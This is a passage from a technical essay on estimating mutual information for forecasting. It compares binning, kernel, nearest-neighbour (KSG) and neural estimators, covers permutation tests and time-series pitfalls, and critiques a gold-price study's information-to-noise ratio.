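No choice of bins makes such a weak predictor stand out. The ordinary correlation coefficient doesn't reliably detect it either, since the true correlation is 0.1 and the standard error with 200 observations is 0.07. A predictor with an R² of 10% is easier to detect, because three bins preserve about 0.03 nats of its information, more than four times the standard deviation.

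With ten bins, the average invented amount falls to 0.005 nats only after about 8,000 observations, or 32 years of daily market prices.

Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, describe binning methods that try many ways of drawing the bins and keep the one with the highest mutual information. This makes sense with unlimited data, because binning can only lose information. But in a small sample, an unrestricted search tends to pick the bins that produce the most spurious information, so several of these methods penalize the number of bins.

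### Kernel density estimates

Kernel methods replace the bins with smooth curves. The forecaster places a small bump, usually a normal curve, on each observation and adds the bumps together. For a single variable the estimated density is

p̂(x) = (1/(Nh)) Σ K((x − x_i)/h),

where K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, is its width. After doing the same for Y and for the pair, the forecaster averages ln [p̂(x,y) / (p̂(x) p̂(y))] over the observations. Xu and Zhao estimated the entropies in their gold-price study with kernels.

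The bandwidth matters as much as the bin width did. If it is very small, each observation sits under its own bump, the joint density appears to be concentrated on the pairs in the sample, and the estimate is too high. A large bandwidth blurs the relationship and makes the estimate too low. For normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, a bandwidth of 0.3 standard deviations gives 0.75 nats instead of the true 0.83, even with unlimited data.

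### The nearest-neighbour method

The most widely used estimator for continuous data, usually called KSG, comes from *Estimating Mutual Information* by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004). It adapts to the data, using small areas where observations are dense and larger areas where they are sparse. The forecaster chooses a small number k, such as 3, and then takes three steps.

1. For each observation, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the plane of predictor and target. The distance between two observations is the larger of their difference in X and their difference in Y, so this step draws a square around each observation.
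2. Count n_x, the number of other observations whose X value is closer than this distance, whatever their Y value. Count n_y in the same way.
3. Average over all observations and calculate

I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects for small counts. Its values at positive whole numbers follow from ψ(1) ≈ −0.577 and ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n.

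For example, with 200 observations and k = 3, suppose the square around one observation reaches its third neighbour, and that 12 observations are within the same distance in X and 15 in Y. If the variables were independent, one would expect about 12 × 15/200 = 0.9 observations in the square, but there are three. This observation contributes

0.923 + 5.296 − 2.526 − 2.741 = 0.95 nats.

Other observations contribute less or even a negative amount, and the estimate is the average of them all.

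The formula comes from an older estimator of entropy. The share of the distribution that lies within reach of the k-th neighbour has an average logarithm of exactly ψ(k) − ψ(N). If the density is constant over that small area, the share also equals the density times the area. Writing ε for the side of the square, this gives

h(X,Y) ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(k) + 2 × average of ln ε.

The same argument works for X alone, with n_x + 1 in place of k and a strip of width ε in place of the square:

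h(X) ≈ ψ(N) − average of ψ(n_x + 1) + average of ln ε.

The entropy of Y has the same form. Adding h(X) and h(Y) and subtracting h(X,Y) cancels every ln ε and leaves the KSG formula. (The strip argument is exact for only one of the two variables at each observation, because the k-th neighbour normally lies on only one pair of the square's sides.)

Estimating the three entropies separately with the same k would probably leave biases that do not cancel, as *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) also points out. The k-th neighbour is further away in the plane than along a single axis, so the three estimates would use neighbourhoods of different sizes.

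Kraskov and colleagues found that the average KSG estimate is zero, to within about 0.001 nats or less, when the variables are independent. This held for normal, uniform and exponential variables and many sample sizes, but they had no proof. So KSG does not have the average error that makes binning unreliable. Single estimates still scatter on both sides of zero, so a small positive one is weak evidence of a relationship.

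A larger k reduces the scatter but enlarges the areas, so the assumption of constant density becomes less accurate. *Evaluation of mutual information estimators on nonlinear dynamic systems* (2008) likens a large k to having few bins. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a k of 2 to 4 for measuring information. They recommend a much larger k, up to about half the sample size, for testing whether there is any information, because the systematic error vanishes for independent variables and only the scatter matters.

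Rounding in real data, such as prices to the nearest cent, produces ties that make the counts wrong. Adding a tiny amount of random noise fixes this. The forecaster should also take logarithms of very skewed variables before estimating. This doesn't change the true mutual information, but in one of Kraskov and colleagues' examples the method failed on the original values and gave excellent results on their logarithms. If one variable is continuous and the other is a category, such as air pressure and whether it rains, the forecaster needs a modified version of the method, like the one in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019).

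### Neural networks and diffusion models

Neural estimators learn to distinguish real pairs from pairs that someone has made by matching each X with a randomly chosen Y. Many of them use the formula

I(X;Y) = maximum over T of { E[T(X,Y)] − ln E[exp T(X′,Y′)] },

where (X,Y) is a real pair, (X′,Y′) is a random match, and the network provides the scoring function T. The best possible T is ln [p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], apart from a constant. An imperfect network gives a value that is too low. The network can also memorise its training data and give a value that is too high, so one trains it on part of the sample and calculates the estimate on the rest. MINE is the best-known method of this kind, and InfoNCE uses a related formula.

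*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) also describes estimators based on diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. One of these, MINDE, gradually adds random noise to X. At each noise level, a network learns the direction in which the probability of the noisy X rises fastest, once with Y as an input and once without. If Y carries no information about X, the two directions are the same. The estimate is half the average squared difference between them, added up over all noise levels.

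With few observations, the network learns both directions poorly. When the variables are independent, any difference between the errors in the two directions adds to the estimated information, because a squared difference cannot be negative.

A simpler way to use models is to estimate H(Y) and H(Y|X) separately from log loss and subtract the second from the first, much like the held-out measure of usable information described earlier. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, recommend this approach when mutual information is large, although the estimate is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound.

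### Why more predictors need more data

Information is much harder to estimate for several predictors together than for one. With ten bins per variable and 200 observations, one irrelevant predictor appears to provide 0.24 nats, two appear to provide 1.4, and three appear to provide 2.2. The largest possible value is about 2.3 nats, the entropy of the target. Three predictors have 1,000 possible combinations of bins, so most observations are the only one in their combination, and a combination with a single observation seems to determine the target exactly.

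Nearest-neighbour methods have a similar problem. Suppose 200 observations are evenly spread over the range of every variable. With one predictor and one target, a square containing three neighbours covers about 12% of each variable's range. With eight predictors and a target, a nine-dimensional cube containing three neighbours covers about 63% of each range. Even with 1,200 observations, the number of days in each of Xu and Zhao's training sets, it covers 51%. The neighbours then include days that differ in almost every variable, so the density is unlikely to be constant among them.

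Mutual information is easier to estimate under strong assumptions. If everything is jointly normal, the forecaster can fit a linear regression and estimate it as −½ ln(1 − R²). With d irrelevant predictors and N observations, this estimate is too high by about d/(2N) nats on average, or 0.02 nats for eight predictors and 200 observations. However, the formula misses non-linear relationships.

McAllester and Stratos prove that without assumptions nobody can guarantee that mutual information is large. Suppose a forecaster sees 200 values of a discrete predictor, all different. The predictor may have infinitely many possible values, but if it had only 40,000, all equally likely, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no repeats. So the forecaster can't rule out an entropy as low as ln 40,000, or 10.6 nats, and mutual information can't be larger than the predictor's entropy.

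Their theorem makes this precise. Take any method that turns N observations, with N at least 50, into a lower limit for mutual information, and suppose the limit is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. Then in at least 96% of samples the limit is no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats.

For 200 observations the ceiling is 15.6 nats. Forecasters normally use predictors that provide less than one nat, so the ceiling hardly affects them, but they have difficulty telling 0.05 nats from zero.

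### Forty tests with known answers

Testing an estimator requires data whose true mutual information is known. Researchers long relied on normal variables, for which mutual information is unusually easy to estimate. Czyż and colleagues start with normal or Student variables and then stretch, bend or twist X and Y separately. Reversible transformations of this kind leave the mutual information unchanged, so the true value is still known for the more complicated data.

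They built forty tasks this way, with 1 to 25 variables on each side and up to about 2 nats of information. They compared nine estimators: KSG, two based on bins, one on kernels, four on neural networks, and a linear method that assumes normal distributions. They ran each estimator on ten samples of 10,000 observations per task.

Most of the tasks with one variable on each side were easy. KSG and the neural networks did best overall, while the bin and kernel methods became unusable with four or more variables in total. The linear method did surprisingly well on mildly distorted normal data but failed on strongly twisted data.

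KSG underestimated the information when only a few of many variables were relevant. With five variables on each side and only two related pairs, its estimate was about 70% of the true value, and with 25 on each side it was only 10%. The neural networks were better at finding the relevant pairs. *Evaluation of Mutual Information Estimators for Time Series* (2009) had repeated an earlier recommendation to use KSG for data with many dimensions. These results contradict that recommendation when most of the variables are irrelevant.

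No estimator handled long tails well. In the Student tasks, X and Y are uncorrelated but share a random scale, so both tend to be large together. KSG and the neural networks clearly underestimated the mutual information when the tails were heavy, and the linear method gave erratic results. Compressing the extreme values helped somewhat, but the estimates were still much worse than for normal data. Czyż and colleagues suspect that some of the information lies in regions that samples rarely reach, and consider the problem unsolved.

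This matters for financial forecasts because market returns have heavy tails and turbulent days often affect many markets at once. For two uncorrelated Student-t variables with three degrees of freedom, the shared scale alone provides 0.042 nats of mutual information, as much as a normal predictor with an R² of 8%. An estimator that misses this information will undervalue predictors of volatility. The error matters little to someone forecasting only the average return, because this information doesn't improve that forecast.

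Czyż and colleagues also looked for the smallest sample that gave an estimate between two-thirds and one and a half times the true value. KSG and the linear method typically needed very few observations, while the neural networks couldn't use fewer than about 500 because of how they split the data. For a forecaster with a few predictors and a few hundred observations, this favours KSG, with the linear method as a check.

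However, the tasks contain much stronger relationships than most forecasters see. The basic normal task has a correlation of 0.75, which is 0.41 nats. An estimator that is accurate to within a third at 0.41 nats may not be that accurate at 0.005 nats, where its error would have to be below 0.002 nats.

### A 2026 comparison without an overall winner

Foresti and colleagues tested seven estimators on a wider range of data. They used artificial distributions with true mutual information from 0 to 10 nats in steps of one, and images paired so that their mutual information was known. For example, they paired images that shared only the kind of object they showed.

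One experiment varied the sample size. X and Y each had four normal variables, and each variable in X had a correlation of 0.99 with its partner in Y, so the true mutual information was 8 nats. WKL is another nearest-neighbour method.

| Estimator | 100 observations (nats) | 1,000 observations (nats) | 100,000 observations (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 3.35 | 5.16 | 7.38 |
| WKL | 8.35 | 8.62 | 8.23 |
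| MINE | 6.22 | 6.71 | 6.66 |
| InfoNCE | 5.09 | 5.80 | 5.95 |
| MINDE, conditional version | 360.22 | 28.90 | 7.81 |

These are averages over ten runs. WKL is closest for small samples, but its estimates from 100 observations had a standard deviation of about 2 nats, compared with 0.08 for KSG. The diffusion method is useless with 100 observations but is the most accurate in the table with 100,000.

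The most accurate method depended on the data. For two sets of 64 normal variables with a true mutual information of 128 nats, the diffusion method estimated 100 nats, while MINE estimated less than 10 and KSG estimated 5. On 16-number summaries of photographs, KSG was almost exactly right, but WKL's errors were as large as the true value, as they would be if it had returned zero every time. On 512-number summaries, the neural methods were accurate to within about 0.05 nats, the diffusion methods failed numerically, and KSG took too long to run.

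Foresti and colleagues conclude that there is "no universal winner". Some of the reasons apply to any estimator. If a small part of the data contains most of the information, every estimate will vary a lot between samples. The insurer's perfect warning of a disaster that happens once in a thousand years is an extreme case. Two hundred years of records have an 82% chance of containing no disaster, and then no method can detect any information.

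They also show that a small error in a correlation r changes the result of the normal formula for mutual information by r/(1 − r²) times that error. This factor is very large when r is close to 1, which helps explain why every method did poorly when the mutual information was very large. For a forecaster with a correlation of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.07, the factor is only about 0.1, but the resulting error of 0.007 nats is still larger than the 0.005 nats the forecaster wants to measure.

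Foresti and colleagues found that no method outperformed nearest-neighbour methods, which need little computation, when there were few variables, weak relationships and small samples. For normal variables, KSG's average error was 0.00 nats when the true mutual information was zero and 0.01 when it was 1 nat. The conditional diffusion method's average errors were 0.02 and 0.11. A forecaster with a few hundred observations therefore has no reason to train a neural network to estimate mutual information. The results are less useful for judging how well the methods distinguish between weak predictors, because the smallest nonzero mutual information in these simulated tests was 1 nat, which is equivalent to an R² of 86% for a single normal predictor.

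They also found that KSG was most accurate with k = 1. A small k suits strong relationships, because a larger k averages over a larger neighborhood and blurs a narrow pattern. When testing whether a weak predictor contains any information at all, the scatter of the estimates matters more than this blurring, so a larger k is better.

### A bias towards smooth relationships

KSG can also rank predictors wrongly because of the shape of their relationship with the target. *Smoothness Bias in Relevance Estimators for Feature Selection in Regression* (Degeest, Verleysen and Frénay) compared three targets, each a sine wave of the predictor plus random noise, with frequencies of one, three and nine times a base frequency. At the same level of noise, an ideal forecaster could predict all three equally well.

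With few observations, KSG gave the fastest wave a much lower score. The nearest neighbours of each observation were spread over a large part of a wave, so the target varied a lot among them, and this variation lowered the score as noise would. In small samples, a predictor with a smooth but noisy relationship to the target could therefore rank above one with a precise but fast-changing relationship. The bias disappeared after a few thousand observations.

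Degeest and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, the Delta Test, which takes half the average squared difference between each observation's target and that of its nearest neighbour in the predictor. This estimates the variance of the noise, and therefore the lowest possible mean squared error. The test has the same bias, and with 40 observations it ranked the precise fast wave below two much noisier slow ones. The order was correct with 70 observations, and the bias was gone by about 300. A forecaster who cares about squared error and has a few hundred observations might prefer the Delta Test to mutual information.

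The bias is less harmful if the forecaster will later fit a model to the same few hundred observations, since a fast-changing relationship will also be hard for the model to learn. It is a bigger problem if the forecaster already knows the shape of the relationship, such as a weekly cycle in sales, and could build it into the model.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. The forecaster estimates the mutual information, then shuffles the target values to pair them randomly with the predictor values, and estimates it again. The estimates from 999 shuffles show what the estimator gives when there is no relationship. If 20 of them are at least as high as the original, the p-value is (20 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 2.1%.

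The test works even with a biased estimator. Shuffled data have the same number of observations, bins and distribution of each variable as the original data, so the upward bias affects both estimates. With ten bins and 200 observations, an estimate of 0.24 nats would be ordinary for shuffled data.

In 2007, François, Rossi, Wertz and Verleysen proposed using resampling to choose the estimator's settings as well. For each possible k, they estimate the mutual information on several subsets of the data, both with the real pairs and with shuffled pairs. They then choose the k that best separates the two groups of estimates relative to their spread. They add predictors one at a time and use a permutation test to decide when to stop.

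Testing many candidates produces false positives. If none of the 36 possible predictors of the gold price were informative, about two would still pass at the 5% level, as would about 1.5 million of the 30 million possible sets of eight. A forecaster who picks the candidate with the highest score should therefore repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset and compare that score with the highest score from each repeat.

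### Series with memory

Shuffling assumes that the observations are independent, but many time series change slowly, so if today's value is high, tomorrow's probably will be too. Two unrelated series of this kind can easily both be high for several months, and a sample of 200 days may contain only a few such periods. Shuffling single days breaks up these periods, so the shuffled data show much weaker chance relationships than the original series would.

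For two unrelated series that both follow an AR(1) process with coefficient φ, the variance of their sample correlation is approximately

(1/N) × (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²).

The table shows what this means for 200 observations if the forecaster uses the linear formula for mutual information and a shuffle test at the 5% level. The figures are approximate, especially in the last row.

| φ in both series | Equivalent number of independent observations | Unrelated pairs that pass the test |
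|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 44 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 66% |

If only one of the series has memory, the sample correlation behaves as it would for independent observations, and the shuffle test is about right. The test can still mislead when applied to market returns. Returns are hardly correlated from one day to the next, but their *size* persists because turbulent days come in clusters. Mutual information picks up relationships between the sizes, so two unrelated markets can appear related in the test if they happened to be turbulent at the same time.

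A better test keeps each series' memory while breaking the link between them. One such test cuts the predictor into blocks of consecutive days and shuffles the blocks. Each block has to be long enough for the memory to fade. With φ = 0.5, the correlation falls below 0.05 after five days, so 200 days provide up to 40 blocks. With φ = 0.95, it takes 59 days, which leaves three blocks and only six possible orders. In that case, the 200 days contain too little independent evidence for a useful test.

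Another way is to shift the whole predictor by a random number of days and move the values that fall off the end to the beginning. This keeps all the memory except at the join, but there are at most N − 1 different shifts, and similar shifts give similar results.

A third option is to create artificial series called surrogates. The forecaster uses a Fourier transform to split the predictor into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave to a random starting point without changing its height, and adds the waves back together. The surrogate keeps the original's autocorrelation but loses its clusters of turbulent days, so blocks are usually better for market returns.

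All these tests check only whether the predictor is related to the target. To find out whether it adds anything to the target's own past, the forecaster still needs the held-out comparison described earlier.

### Trends and random walks

The problem is worst for series that never settle around a fixed level. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an independent random step, and many prices behave roughly like this. Two long, independent random walks have an average squared correlation of about 0.24, so the linear formula gives at least 0.14 nats on average. Collecting more data does not help, because the average squared correlation is about the same for 20,000 steps as for 2,000.

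Nearest-neighbour estimators have a further problem with such series. Neither walk moves far in a day, so in both series the value on day 100 is close to those on days 99 and 101. A point's nearest neighbours in the plane are therefore often adjacent days, and KSG counts their closeness as a relationship between the two variables. One can exclude days that are close in time from the neighbour search, but both series still wander slowly.

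Steady trends have the same effect. If a trend accounts for 90% of the variance in each of two series, and the rest is independent noise, their correlation is 0.9 and the formula gives 0.83 nats. The number of mobile phones in one country and the price of bread in another could produce such a result.

The usual remedy is to difference the data first, replacing each value with its change since the previous period, or each price with its percentage change. The changes in two independent random walks are independent of each other and of their own past values, so the estimators and the shuffle test work as intended. Differencing also turns a steady trend into a constant, which has no effect on mutual information.

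Differencing also gives a more relevant target. Today's price is highly informative about tomorrow's price level, even if the change between them is unpredictable. Any predictor that follows today's price will therefore have high mutual information with tomorrow's level, although it may not improve on the forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's.

However, differencing can remove useful information if two series share a long-run path. Suppose the same company's shares trade in two cities. Both prices wander, but the gap between them tends to close, so a large gap today helps to forecast tomorrow's changes. Yesterday's changes alone don't show how large the gap is. The forecaster can keep this information by adding the gap as a predictor, which is safe because the gap does not wander.

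## The gold-price study that used the ratio

Xu and Zhao introduced the information-to-noise ratio to explain a surprising result. They forecast the London gold price better from assets with weak links to the rest of the market than from assets with strong links. The two groups had nearly the same mutual information with gold, but the weakly linked group had a much higher ratio. From this they inferred that the ratio may matter more than mutual information. Their forecasting result has some support, but their explanation fails because quoting the same prices in different units reverses which group has the higher ratio.

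Zhao and Xu later revised the paper and retitled it *How does node centrality in a financial network affect asset price prediction?* (2023). In the first abstract they wrote that weakly linked assets "have better forecasting ability", and in the revised one they added "usually". They also added advice to include weakly linked assets as well as strongly linked ones when choosing predictors of a price.

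### Central and peripheral assets

For each day, Xu and Zhao built a network of their 37 assets from the correlations over the previous 1,200 trading days, nearly five years. They then ranked the assets by eigenvector centrality, which gives asset i the score

c_i = (1/λ) Σ_j w_ij c_j,

where w_ij is the strength of the link between assets i and j, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. An asset scores highly if it has strong links to other assets that also score highly. Suppose two share indices have a link of 0.8 with each other, and each has a link of 0.2 with silver. Silver's score is then 45% of each index's.

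Share indices tend to move together, so they will be at the centre of a network that includes many of them. In the first test, the main Canadian index and the British FTSE 100 were among the five most central assets on all 300 days. The London silver price and New York silver futures were always among the five least central. In the second test, the American S&P 500 was among the five most central on 243 days, and the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, was among the five least central on 241. Centrality describes an asset's links with the whole network, so a central asset need not have a strong link with gold.

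The first test ran from 5 March 2019 to 28 April 2020, which includes the market crash at the start of the pandemic, and the second from 5 February 2021 to 31 March 2022. Each covered 300 trading days. For each day, Xu and Zhao selected the six, eight or ten most central assets other than gold and, separately, the same number of the least central ones. They trained on the preceding 1,200 days and forecast each price from prices on the previous two days. Their method splits a price series into components that fluctuate at different speeds and forecasts with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

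The ranking used only data up to the day before, so a forecaster could have followed the rule at the time. Luck also had less influence on the result than it would have had in a search through 30 million possible sets of eight.

### The forecasts of gold

Xu and Zhao mainly judged forecasts by direction. A forecast counts as right if it is on the same side of the previous day's price as the actual price.

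| Test | Predictors | Direction right, most central | Direction right, least central | Root mean squared error, most central (dollars) | Root mean squared error, least central (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 54.33% | 59.67% | 23.77 | 21.77 |
| First | 8 | 55.67% | 61.67% | 21.83 | 20.68 |
| First | 10 | 55.00% | 59.00% | 25.99 | 22.44 |
| Second | 6 | 54.67% | 59.00% | 22.31 | 20.47 |
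| Second | 8 | 57.33% | 62.00% | 21.86 | 21.70 |
| Second | 10 | 55.67% | 59.67% | 21.75 | 21.23 |

The peripheral assets did better on both measures in all six comparisons. Xu and Zhao repeated the forecasts with a deep extreme learning machine, a kind of neural network that trains quickly. Forecasts from the peripheral assets again had the right direction more often in all six comparisons, by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points. Their root mean squared error was lower in four and practically the same in the other two.

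These twelve results overlap a great deal. The eight least central assets include the six, the ten include the eight, and both methods forecast the same days, so there are in effect two tests, one for each period.

With eight predictors in the first test, the peripheral group was right on 185 days and the central group on 167, a gap of 6 percentage points. If the two sets of forecasts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.0 points, making the gap about 1.5 standard errors. Averaging the two periods gives a gap of 5.3 points, or 1.9 standard errors, which is just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

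The evidence may be stronger than that, because both groups forecast the same price on the same days. The standard error of the lead therefore depends on the number of days when exactly one group was right. Independent forecasts with these accuracies would produce about 146 such days. If there were only 80, the 18-day lead in the first test would be two standard errors on its own.

Half right is not the proper benchmark for direction, since a forecaster who always expects a rise is right whenever the price rises. If gold rose on 54% of days, this rule would do almost as well as the central group. (A forecast of exactly no change would score 100%, because the study's formula counts ties as correct. This hardly matters for a random forest, which almost never returns exactly the previous price.)

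The sizes of the errors are less impressive. The study's gold forecasts have average percentage errors of 0.81% to 1.12%, but the results tables do not include a no-change forecast for comparison. The average percentage error of a no-change forecast is the average daily move. If that was 0.7%, a plausible figure for gold in those years, the no-change forecast would beat every gold forecast in the study. A forecaster can get the direction right and still do worse than "no change" by exaggerating the moves.

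The directional accuracy, by contrast, looks almost too good. Being right 61.67% of the time earns a trader about 23% of the average move each day, if accuracy is the same for large and small moves. With an average move of 0.7%, that is about 40% a year before trading costs, in one of the most closely watched markets. Anyone repeating the study should check that each day's decomposition uses only earlier prices, because later ones would leak the answer. A leak would probably raise accuracy for both groups, so it would cast more doubt on the 61.67% than on the gap between the groups.

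### Information and noise in the two groups

Xu and Zhao first measured how varied each group was using principal components, which are weighted combinations of the series chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible. In the first test, the eight central assets largely duplicated one another, because a single component captured 80% of their variation. The eight peripheral assets needed 3.9 components on average.

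They then estimated the entropies for each test day from a window of 1,201 days. The table shows the average entropies over each test and the random forest's directional accuracy.

| Test and group | Mutual information (nats) | Predictor noise (nats) | Information-to-noise ratio | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, central | 1.42 | 47.54 | 2.99% | 55.67% |
| First, peripheral | 1.49 | 12.98 | 11.67% | 61.67% |
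| Second, central | 1.47 | 42.27 | 3.48% | 57.33% |
| Second, peripheral | 1.52 | 25.72 | 6.70% | 62.00% |

In the first test, the peripheral group had more mutual information on only 169 of the 300 days, but its ratio was higher on all 300. Xu and Zhao therefore suggest that the ratio may be the more important measure, though their conclusion states this without the "may".

The 300 days are much closer to one independent comparison than to 300, because consecutive windows share 1,200 of their 1,201 days, and even the first and last windows of a test share 902. A difference present at the start will therefore often last to the end.

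The averages do not favour the ratio either. Mutual information ranks the four cases in the same order as their directional accuracy, while the ratio reverses the top two. Those two cases differ by only one correct day in 300, so it is fairer to call the two measures tied here. But the peripheral group's ratio fell by more than two-fifths between the tests without any loss of accuracy, which is hard to explain if accuracy depends on the ratio.

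Nearly all of the difference in the ratio comes from its denominator. In the first test, the peripheral group's ratio was 3.9 times the central group's, but it would have been only 1.05 times as high if the two groups had had equal noise.

### The same prices in other units

The noise is a differential entropy, which depends on the units of measurement, and the study's figures are consistent with raw prices. For a normal variable, an entropy of h nats corresponds to a standard deviation of e^h/√(2πe). The Canadian index's entropy of 8.25 nats therefore corresponds to 926 points, and silver's 1.78 nats to 1.43 dollars. Both are reasonable standard deviations over five years for an index at around 16,000 points and a metal at around 16 dollars an ounce. If Xu and Zhao had divided each series by its standard deviation, the entropy of any single series would have been at most 1.42 nats.

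So the central group is "noisy" largely because share indices run into the thousands. Dividing a series by 100 lowers its entropy by ln 100, or 4.605 nats, and dividing all eight lowers their joint entropy by 36.84. The mutual information stays the same. (This assumes that the width of the kernels scales with the data, as it normally does.)

| Units of the eight central series, first test | Noise (nats) | Ratio, central group | Ratio, peripheral group |
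|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 47.54 | 3.0% | 11.7% |
| Divided by 100 | 10.70 | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| Divided by 1,000 | −7.72 | −18.4% | 11.7% |

Any divisor between about 83 and 380 gives the central group the higher ratio. In the second test, dividing by 100 raises the central group's ratio to 27%, compared with 6.7% for the peripheral group. The choice of divisor doesn't affect how well either group forecasts gold.

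Putting every series on the same scale would be fairer, but the explanation might still fail. Suppose all the series are standardised and jointly normal. If the eight central ones are equally correlated and one component captures 80% of their variation, their joint entropy is 7.1 nats and their ratio is 25%. If the peripheral group needs four equal components to reach 80%, and four smaller equal components account for the rest, its joint entropy is 10.5 nats and its ratio is 17%. The central group would have the higher ratio because its members duplicate one another.

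Either group could truly rank higher, because the peripheral group also contains near-duplicates. In the first test, that group always included both silver prices, and a close enough duplicate lowers the measured noise.

### How much information a correct direction contains

The 1.49 nats are the same in any units. But they can't be information about the direction of the next day's move. Suppose rises and falls are equally common, and a forecast of either is right with probability p. The forecast then provides

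I = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) nats

about the direction, which is close to 2(p − ½)² when p is not far from one half.

| Direction right | Information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 52% | 0.001 |
| 55.67% | 0.006 |
| 61.67% | 0.027 |
| 70% | 0.082 |
| 90% | 0.368 |
| 100% | 0.693 |

The peripheral group's 61.67% directional accuracy corresponds to about 0.03 nats, roughly a fiftieth of the estimated 1.49 nats. Even perfect directional forecasts would require only 0.693 nats.

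Predictors can also contain information about the size of a move, which this calculation leaves out. If the forecast signal and the next day's change were jointly normal, 61.67% accuracy would mean a correlation of 0.36 between them and 0.069 nats of mutual information. That is still less than a twentieth of 1.49. (It would also mean an R² of 13%, which is very high for daily price changes.)

The figure is large because Xu and Zhao measured information about the *level* of the gold price. For normally distributed variables, 1.49 nats corresponds to an R² of 95%. Yesterday's gold price already provides most of the information about today's level, and prices that wander over time can seem related by chance. Their formula for mutual information also contains no time lag. If it pairs prices from the same day, some of the information arrives too late to use in a forecast.

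A check against the forecast errors supports this reading. In the second test, gold's entropy was 6.76 nats and the peripheral group's information was 1.52 nats. By the entropy bound on squared error, any forecast based on those predictors alone would have a root mean squared error of at least about 46 dollars. The actual error was only 21.70 dollars because the forecasts also used gold's own recent prices. The comparison is rough, since the bound applies to the whole five-year window and the error only to the test days. It would have been more useful to measure the information the other assets add to gold's recent prices, or the information they share with the next day's price change.

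The entropy of gold has the same limitation. It rose from 5.86 nats in the first test to 6.76 in the second, which Xu and Zhao take as a sign of greater uncertainty. If the price were normally distributed, this would correspond to a rise in its standard deviation over the window from 85 to 209 dollars. But a price that climbs steadily for years also has a wide range, and it isn't necessarily hard to forecast from one day to the next. The random forest's percentage errors were smaller in the second test.

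The estimates are also uncertain, because each describes nine variables with 1,201 days of data. A common rule of thumb gives a kernel width of 0.58 standard deviations in nine dimensions. If the data were normal, a typical day's own kernel would then add about ten times as much to the estimated density at that day's position as the other 1,200 kernels combined. An estimate that includes each day's own kernel would be roughly half a nat even if the eight predictors carried no information. The difference between the central and peripheral groups was only 0.07 nats in the first test and 0.05 in the second.

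### Forecasts of central and peripheral assets

In the second half of the study, Xu and Zhao asked which assets are easier to forecast. They took the most and least central assets as targets and used the other 36 as predictors. They reduced the predictors to ten principal components, which kept 97% to 98% of the variation, and compared the targets by their information rate, I(X;Y)/h(Y).

| Target | Place in the network | Direction right | R² | Mutual information (nats) | Target's entropy (nats) | Information rate |
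|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian index | Central | 55.33% | 0.94 | 2.00 | 8.25 | 24% |
| FTSE 100 | Central | 55.00% | 0.97 | 2.11 | 7.63 | 28% |
| London silver | Peripheral | 63.00% | 0.92 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 88% |
| Silver futures | Peripheral | 61.67% | 0.90 | 1.56 | 1.79 | 88% |
| S&P 500 | Central | 54.33% | 0.94 | 2.62 | 7.43 | 35% |
| VIX | Peripheral | 61.33% | 0.73 | 1.37 | 3.38 | 41% |

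The first four targets belong to the first test and the last two to the second. The direction of the peripheral targets was easier to forecast, and the second learning method gave the same result, with gaps of 4 to 8 points. Xu and Zhao attribute this to the higher information rates.

Those rates also depend on the units. Quoting London silver in cents instead of dollars raises its entropy to 6.39 nats and cuts its rate from 88% to about 25%, level with the Canadian index. Quoting the Canadian index in thousands of points raises its rate to 149%, although a predictor can't remove more than 100% of the uncertainty.

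Even in the original units, the rates do not correspond closely to accuracy. In the second test, the VIX's rate was 5 points above the S&P 500's, and its directional accuracy was 7 points higher. In the first test, the rates differed by about 60 points, but the gap in accuracy was similar, at 6 to 8 points.

Mutual information is a worse guide to forecast accuracy here than it was for the gold forecasts. The three targets with the most mutual information, all share indices, had the lowest directional accuracy. This is less surprising if the figures measure information about price levels rather than the next day's move. The other 36 assets include many share indices that have risen and fallen together for years, so their prices can be a good guide to another index's level without indicating which way it will move the next day.

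The R² values also refer to levels, so high values are not strong evidence of skill. A no-change forecast of a 300-day random walk typically has an R² of about 0.97, and none of the six targets had a higher R².

Xu and Zhao noticed that the targets ranked in opposite orders on direction and size of error, since the peripheral targets had larger percentage errors. To find out why, they simulated prices with geometric Brownian motion, in which prices move at random around a fixed rate of growth. With no growth, their forecasts got the direction right about half the time whatever the volatility, but the errors were larger for the more volatile series. With equal volatility, faster growth made the direction easier to forecast and left the size of the errors almost unchanged.

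The researchers conclude that directional accuracy depends mainly on information, while the size of the errors also depends on volatility. They treat growth as a kind of information. The simulations show why a volatile asset like silver can have larger errors even when its direction is easier to predict. But a constant rate of growth has no mutual information with anything, because it never varies. It improves directional accuracy by making rises more common than falls, so the simulations don't support the information rate as an explanation.

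The VIX may be easier to forecast because, unlike a share index, it tends to return to its usual range after a sharp rise. Its past values would then give some indication of its direction, regardless of its place in the network.

### Other explanations for the better gold forecasts

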